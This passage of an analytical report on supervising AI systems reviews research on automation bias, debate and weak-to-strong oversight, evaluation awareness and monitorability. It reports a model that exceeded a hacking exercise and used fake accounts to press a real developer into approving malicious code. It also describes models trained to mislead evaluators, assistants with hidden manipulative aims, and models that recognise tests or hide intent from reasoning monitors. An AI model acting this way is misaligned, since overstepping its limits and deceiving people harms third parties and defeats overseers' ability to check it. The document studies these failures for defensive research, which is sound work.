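Mitchell and colleagues also cite a small study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025). It divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of their brains was the least closely linked. Most people in that group couldn't accurately quote from an essay they had just written.

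That is weak evidence of lasting harm, because people who let a chatbot do much of the writing would be expected to show less brain activity related to writing. A fourth session tested what happened when participants switched conditions, but only 18 people took part. Those who gave up ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity than the group that had worked without tools. But that group had practised writing this way for three sessions, so the gap could reflect practice rather than damage from ChatGPT. The study also didn't test oversight.

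Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that people evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they authorise an agent's actions as its plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between the two tools is real, but the claim about the pace of change is a prediction, and testing it would require repeated surveys of users over several years.

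Their proposed remedies involve both developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, group related actions into one review, and request approval only for decisions that need human judgement. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also make sure the person approving a piece of work doesn't benefit from its approval.

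Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in agents' work. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. An employer could reduce that problem by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it had planted. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other proposals involve a form of workplace surveillance, because they track how long people spend on each review.

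### When losing a skill does no harm

If a tool is reliable and always available, its users can spend their time on something more useful than the skill it replaced. Few people regret that they can't start a car with a hand crank. Similarly, a patient may reasonably care more about whether a doctor and an AI together prevent cancer than about how well the doctor performs alone.

There is some evidence that patients have better outcomes when doctors use AI in colonoscopies. HMP Global Learning Network reports a national comparison of matched patients. Of those who had a colonoscopy in the AI era, 0.11% developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months later, compared with 0.21% of those who had one before it. Other parts of care may also have improved over the same years. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI colonoscopy reduces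 bowel cancer or deaths from it.

How much a loss of skill matters depends partly on how often the tool is unavailable. Suppose AI raises a clinic's detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, the average gain in 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, while doctors' rate without it falls by 6 points. The clinic's overall detection rate still rises if the AI is running for at least 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials compared AI with doctors whose unaided performance had already fallen. If it had fallen by the full 6 points, the gain over their original performance would be only 2.1 points, and the AI would have to be running for at least 74% of examinations.

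The case for keeping a skill also depends on whether the work can be postponed when the tool fails. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies until the software is working again, but a crew has to land the plane even if the autopilot has failed. If the work can't be postponed, even a rare failure may justify keeping the skill.

A tool can also be unreliable without its users realising. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't easily have worked out these rates themselves.

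An independent check can make an individual's loss of skill less dangerous, but only for the errors it can detect. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can examine a removed growth and determine whether it was an adenoma, which reveals the AI's false alarms. But the laboratory never receives a growth that both the doctor and the AI missed, and that error may be discovered only years later, as a cancer. Some doctors therefore need to stay able to find growths without the AI, at least to test it on new kinds of patients. A hospital might need only a few of them, but if nobody keeps the skill, the hospital can no longer use doctors to find out what the AI misses.

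### Practice and accountability

Practising without the tool is the obvious remedy. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that pilots should spend less of this practice on handling the controls and more on working out where they are and what the aircraft will do next.

The Polish results suggest that unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill, since the doctors did plenty of it. They may also have needed feedback on how well they were doing, but it is hard to give one doctor reliable feedback. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations by that doctor before the change and 800 after. At the average doctor's pace before AI arrived in Poland, 800 examinations would take almost five years. Hospitals could detect a decline sooner by pooling results across doctors, or by testing doctors on recorded examinations with known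 growths.

Making people accountable can also help. The 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues left open whether feeling accountable made people more careful or careful people felt more accountable. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by telling some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to answer for their performance. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were better at noticing problems the automated aid had missed and less likely to follow its wrong instructions.

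But accountability could also encourage doctors to follow the AI. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may have to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer. Sánchez describes a similar legal problem, in which doctors might be liable both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice. Hospitals could reduce the pressure to agree by asking doctors to record their reasons whether they follow or overrule the AI, and by not accepting "the AI recommended it" as a reason.

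## Experiments in which the judge is weaker than the AI

A hospital may wait years to find out whether a doctor was right to overrule an AI system, and for many decisions nobody ever finds out. Researchers avoid this problem by using questions they already know the answers to. They show a stronger system's work to people or weaker models who don't know the answers, ask them to judge it, and count their mistakes. Most of these experiments test methods of *scalable oversight*, which are ways for people, often helped by AI, to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

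### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many of these methods work only if recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call this assumption fundamental.

In 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, both argued that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Christiano wrote that it is much easier in almost every field of research and development. The same is often true in daily life, where a shopper who couldn't build a phone can still compare two.

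John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued later that year that this doesn't hold in general. He thought people got the intuition from problems like factoring, which computer scientists group into a class because their answers are easy to check. He gave an example where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

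An operator can get around Wentworth's example by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. This rules out some good programs but makes the rest checkable. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether operators can demand work in a form they can check. They can for factoring and formal proofs, but nobody knows how to make pension policy checkable in this way. Shoppers are in between, since they can compare two screens in the shop but not how well the batteries will work in three years. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Leike co-wrote, lists easy evaluation among the special features of problems that oversight methods exploit, which is a weaker claim than saying that checking is always easier.

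### Questions that outsiders can't answer

To test oversight, researchers need questions that are too hard for the judge but have known answers. David Rein and colleagues created such a set, called GPQA, in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so they did about as well as someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest.

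That is some evidence against the view that right answers are easy to recognise. Capable people with plenty of time usually failed to pick the right answer from a list that always included it. But they saw only the options, with no argument or working to examine.

Experts in the relevant fields scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions where they later identified a flaw. When experts disagree with an answer key this often, the key may contain errors, as it did for the physics problems. Researchers therefore often use a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

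In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments on tasks where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, an arrangement known as *sandwiching*. The ordinary people try out methods for getting reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the results. If a method keeps working in these tests, people might also be able to rely on it when no expert knows better than the model.

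### People working with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried a simplified version of sandwiching, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and 100 without.

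| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The assistant alone, using its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| People with the assistant, answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone, but in most experiments on human-AI decisions, the pair does worse than the better partner. One likely reason is that the people and the assistant had different strengths. Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, in a new conversation each time, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up, an independent check that takes seconds.

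The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. When the combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to question them.

The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each of the two groups of five, because both outperformed the assistant without help and so weren't weaker judges. They also told participants the right answer after each question. That helped people work out which strategies were reliable, but someone supervising a system that knows more than any expert wouldn't get that feedback.

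### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Each debater has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't need to find them. The method assumes that it is easier to argue convincingly for the truth than for a lie.

Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read and quote from the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. A tool marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. In a comparison set-up known as *consultancy*, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

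| What the judge had | People's accuracy | Model judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The 21 human judges were almost as accurate as people in an earlier study, who scored 89% on similar questions after reading the text. The judges were also more often right when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and 94% of those judgements were right.

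Khan and colleagues also had each AI system write several versions of its argument and use the most persuasive one. When the judge was a model, this made its decisions more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an operator who asks a chatbot a question and then decides whether to believe the answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. A good chatbot argues for a wrong answer much less than half the time, but when it does, no opponent argues against it.

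The verified quotations may explain much of debate's success. Without them, Khan and colleagues note, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right. The judges' only disadvantage was also that they hadn't read the story, and they might have answered easily if they had. More information may not help judges who lack the skill to follow an argument.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate where skill matters more. It used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, and all the judges were models. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when a weaker judge had the same information as the debaters, it did little or no better with debate than when it answered the question alone.

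Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, which is closer to real use. In consultancy, judges were as likely to believe the adviser when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In debate, they accepted right choices slightly less often than in consultancy but rejected wrong ones much more often. Training a model on such judgements would therefore risk reinforcing more of its errors with consultancy than with debate.

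#### When a critic helps

A more recent experiment helps explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. For the other two, it made no clear difference.

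The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In programming, for example, a critic can name an input that makes the code fail, and the judge can work through the code with that input. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This explanation of when a critic helps is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, all on problems with definite answers.

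Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of trying to win. The weakest model judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse. The comparison by judge strength used only one pair of advising models.

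#### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence the judge in unintended ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows this mathematically. A debater can usually win with many different sets of true arguments, and can choose the set that also serves another aim. In a debate about whether a medicine is safe, for example, the arguments might all be true and still leave the judge with an undeservedly good impression of one manufacturer.

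In Holland and colleagues' formal version, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge penalises only errors above a certain size. If the limit is one percentage point and the true figure is 70%, the debater can report either 69.5% or 70.5% without penalty, and use the choice to hint at something the judge never asked about. Each hint carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for small errors that persist over many rounds, which would limit the hints but give the judge more work. They didn't test whether current models send such hints.

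### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Burns and colleagues studied how a weak judge's mistakes affect a strong model trained on its labels, rather than how to help the judge check each answer. They trained a small model, standing in for future human supervisors, on a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels.

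They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with correct labels. If the strong model scores 75% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. If it only copied the weak model, including its mistakes, it would score 60% and recover nothing.

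On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. GPT-4 had already learned much about language, so the labels only had to show which task to do. Scattered mistakes then matter less, because they don't fit any pattern the model has learned.

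Results were much worse when models had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train assistants. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in practice.

They also list reasons why supervising superhuman systems could be harder. The large model had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, but a superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any human text. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people will say, and might learn to repeat human errors instead of avoiding them. Calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels, so it can't be done for a task where no one knows the right answers.

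### When training rewards approval

Companies commonly train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If raters can't recognise some errors, the training may reward those errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch.

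The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic scores in place of human approval. Story answers were scored by a model trained on human judgements, either of answers to this kind of question or of chatbot answers in general. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges were paid more for correct judgements and didn't know which answers came from the trained model.

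| Task and training score | Wrong judgements, before → after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific score | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general score | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the trained models' answers, even though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. When models were trained with the specific score, people judged their answers about stories less accurately than chance. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain these results. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test people wrote for them.

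#### The failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) re-examined the code and found serious problems in the story experiment. Training cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The scoring model received none of the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the scoring model could reward arguments only for sounding plausible.

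Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general score, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say popular training software commonly shortens inputs. They withheld the stories from the scoring model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. This is a reasonable way to imitate a hurried reviewer, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also have to work without most of the story.

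People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique doesn't change that. But it casts doubt on whether normal training produces such models, at least for the stories. The critique weakens the programming result less. Training also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They also accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

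*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting. Training on human feedback greatly increased the share of a model's responses that got the top satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. On a set of shopping conversations, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims and true but deceptive statements.

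### How oversight changes with the size of the gap

Most of these experiments compare a few judges with a few models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from misbehaving.

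Each model has a general Elo rating, taken from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. It also gets two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The researchers assume that a model's game rating stays flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, and levels off once it has mastered the game. They use the chess rating formula to convert the difference between the two players' game ratings into the overseer's chance of winning.

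Suppose that in some game, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side, and the overseer has a 300-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. If the overseer has a general rating of 1,000 and the opponent 1,400, the opponent is 100 points ahead in the game, so the overseer wins 36% of the time.

The overseer can do better by working in stages. It first checks a model rated 1,200, and if that succeeds, the checked model oversees the one rated 1,400. In each stage the overseer is 100 points ahead in the game and wins 64% of the time. Both stages have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%. Three stages would give only 38%, because each stage is another chance to fail. If overseers had no head start, adding a second stage would lower the chance from 9% to 6%.

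Engels and colleagues used this method to estimate how likely the overseer is to succeed in each game when there is a 400-point gap in general capability between the overseer and the AI, using the best number of stages for that game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
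| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would score 50% in the debates, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. More encouragingly, more capable judges scored higher in debates, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In the coding game, by contrast, the opponent gained more from general ability than the overseer did. Stronger opponents were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

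These percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. AI models played every part, the games were simple, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The researchers also assumed that skill keeps rising in a straight line. The analysis is more useful for showing what to look for in an oversight method: a built-in advantage for the overseer, and tasks where extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. It also shows why small failure rates matter if oversight has to succeed repeatedly, since the chance of at least one failure grows with every round.

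### Help from a second or third model

An overseer can sometimes check a model using another that is no stronger. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small model answer questions and a second calculate how likely each word of the answers was by its own predictions. When the first model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941, the second gave that year a low probability.

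On general-knowledge exam questions, this method gave a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one 73% of the time, on average across pairs of models. The figure was 59% using the first model's own uncertainty, and would be 50% by guessing. Using a much stronger second model made no clear difference on these questions, which suggests that the second model only needed to be different from the first. On some trivia questions, though, the first model's own uncertainty was the better guide. The warning score could help a reviewer decide which answers to read first, but it is too weak to be the only basis for approving answers.

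Formal checks avoid some of the difficulty of judging a persuasive system because, as with Lean's kernel, an eloquent explanation doesn't affect the result. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested model judges on records of AI agents behaving deceptively, pairing each of four judge sizes with each of four agent sizes. Larger agents produced more convincing fake files and reasoning, which swayed ordinary model judges. The smallest judge did far better on the largest agents with formal verification than without it, and this advantage grew with the size of the agent.

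*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies a related idea to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The person accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten checks.

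#### An adviser that watches for manipulation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model, the *warden*, that advises a user during a conversation with an AI assistant. 120 people used the assistant to make decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half the conversations, the assistant had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to pick the weaker candidate. For some users, the warden read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. The warden was a weaker model than the assistant, and it couldn't block anything or see the assistant's private reasoning.

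The manipulative assistant succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped least in the hiring task, where the 19-point drop could have been due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, users with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. If following a manipulative assistant and rejecting an honest one do equal harm, then based on these figures a warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of assistants are manipulative. If following a manipulative assistant does 20 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1%. False alarms may do less harm than these figures suggest, because users who refused an honest assistant access to a folder often suggested a safer alternative, such as uploading particular files.

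### How well models stand in for people

People judged the AI's work in the experiments by Bowman and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, and in parts of those by Khan and colleagues and Wachowiak and colleagues. Fewer than 200 people took part in these four studies in total. The other experiments since 2023 used models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used about five million model responses.

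Two of the studies tested both people and models, and they suggest that models are an unreliable substitute for people. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people were 12 percentage points more accurate than model judges. But people seemed easier to manipulate in Wachowiak and colleagues' work. Without a warden, manipulative assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time when models played the users, about half as often as with real people. The simulations covered more situations and other models, so this isn't a direct comparison. The warden cut manipulation by more than half with both real and simulated users, so models may be more useful for testing whether a method helps than for predicting how often people will still make mistakes.

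AI companies already use models as judges. Elasky and colleagues note that when answers are hard to test automatically, developers rely heavily on ratings by experts or other models to train new models. Companies also use models to critique other models' work, for example in Anthropic's automatic review of code changes. They publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether any use full debates or weak-to-strong training for the models they release.

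## Testing whether an AI system is safe

The judges in those experiments had a particular answer to evaluate. A company about to release a model has to predict how it will behave in millions of future tasks after trying it on only some tasks. If the company can't tell from those trials how the model will behave in use, it can't assess the system.

Any test covers only a sample of situations and can miss a weakness like KataGo's. A test is even less informative if the system can recognise that it is being tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them, so the results did not show how much the cars polluted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model might learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

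### What the 96% figure means

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. One kind of test, an alignment evaluation, checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

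Suspicion this frequent could make tests much weaker. Suppose a flawed model misbehaves in 10% of situations of a certain kind, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 of 100 tests, the testers have a 34% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. They would need about 1,100 tests to raise that chance to 99%, compared with 44 if the model never suspected a test.

The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it always does. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If it is equally suspicious then, suspicion alone can't make it behave better in tests than in use. But a model might recognise a test without writing that down, so counting written remarks could understate the problem.

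An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, mainly to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models tended to distinguish tests from real use and, separately, whether they could, since a model that never brings up whether it is being tested might still answer correctly when asked.

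The most important question about test awareness is whether it changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaving the same way whether or not a model believes it is in a test. A fully invariant model could recognise every test and the results would still be valid. Anthropic reported signs that Mythos 5.2 falls short of this. In 43% of the records from its automated behavioural audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

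### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

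In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

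Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's attacks on people it takes to be imaginary as important evidence that alignment has failed, rather than excuse them. That seems right, because a model that readily persuades itself that its victims are unreal is dangerous in use, whatever it would do if it knew they were real.

Good results are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. An improvement caused by training should carry over to real use, but one caused by awareness may not. Testers could try to find out which it was by running the same scenarios with and without signs of a test, but this would work only if they knew which signs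 the model relies on.

### Selsam's argument

Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who wrote that people are losing ownership of AI-driven research, thinks good test results will soon mean very little. In September, Selsam (2026) argued in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. He wrote that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how models would behave if people truly couldn't constrain them. He also forecasts that models able to escape human control would probably destroy humanity, but his argument about testing doesn't depend on it.

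Selsam starts from the claim that training gives models goals that nobody intended, and that models often go to extremes to achieve them. His main evidence is the recent attacks by groups of OpenAI's agents, in which some agents sacrificed themselves for the benefit of the group. He accepts that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks, but argues that even someone who knew about every mistake in advance wouldn't have predicted this behaviour. The attacks are good evidence that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't foresee, but weaker evidence that it produces lasting goals, because agents might also behave this way out of a habit that appears only in certain situations.

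Selsam also argues that models will recognise even a *honeypot*, a staged opportunity to misbehave. The AISI figure supports this for current alignment tests. But to behave well in tests and still misbehave in real use, a model must reliably tell staged opportunities from real ones. A model that suspected every opportunity was a trap would behave well in real use too, for as long as it remained unsure. Selsam is most worried about the point at which a powerful model knows that people can no longer stop it, and testers can't safely create that situation.

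He also expects developers to make models seem more aligned without making them more aligned. They will invent measures of alignment, he writes, and the scores will rise as they do on every other benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is similarly concerned that it is hard to tell whether training just taught models to do well on today's alignment benchmarks. Keeping some tests out of training helps. But if a developer changes the training each time a model fails those tests, and stops when one passes, the developer has still selected the model for passing.

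#### How much a good result is worth

Selsam's conclusion is that later evidence of good behaviour may be untrustworthy, however much of it there is. Bayes' rule shows when this would be true:

odds of safe after passing = odds before × (chance a safe model passes / chance an unsafe model passes)

Suppose testers start out thinking a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is safe. Suppose also that a safe model always passes.

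| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Odds of safe after a pass | Remaining chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 to 1 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 8 to 1 | 11.1% |
| 98% | 4.1 to 1 | 19.7% |

In the last row, the testers learn almost nothing from the test. Repeating it wouldn't help much if the model recognises every version for the same reason. So Selsam is right about any model that tries to look safe and nearly always succeeds. Current models don't seem to be that consistent. Mythos 5 misbehaved where its testers could see it, and Selsam himself trusts the evidence about today's models. He thinks they may already be at the highest level of ability for which such evidence can be trusted, but he gives no measurement to support this.

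His conclusion is also limited to behaviour without constraints. Tests that a model recognises can still predict how it will behave when it thinks people are watching, and it may think so during much of its work for a company that monitors it. But the company can't use those tests to justify ending its monitoring.

Selsam ends his argument with the fear that AI models may soon give biased advice about alignment, a problem many researchers hope better models will solve. His fear is a conjecture. Researchers could check for crude bias by asking models about questions they have already answered, but they can't do this for the open problems where they most need help.

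### Reading what a model writes while it reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search this text for signs of bad intentions, usually with another model. If this worked perfectly, evaluation awareness would matter less, since the text would reveal when a model behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki thinks the written reasoning of advanced models has become less reliable as evidence of what they intend. Pachocki expects the level of confidence in monitoring to limit how fast AI can progress. His company depends on the method and had just released a new model, so he had little to gain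 from saying that the method was becoming less reliable.

AISI has reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Monitors can still examine an agent's actions as well as its writing, but actions often reveal a problem later than a stated plan would, which matters when an action is hard to undo.

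### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes three main claims about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. First, Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Second, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Third, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, although Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" if misalignment is both pervasive and unnoticed. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. A guide for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

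In October, METR published an outside assessment of these claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

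A fire inspector might similarly judge that a warehouse with an unreliable smoke alarm is probably safe because little inside can burn, not because the alarm is silent. The inspector would have to check again whenever the owner brought in new stock, just as AI systems have to be reassessed when companies release more capable models, which they do every few months. A year earlier, METR had also relied partly on models' limited ability in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

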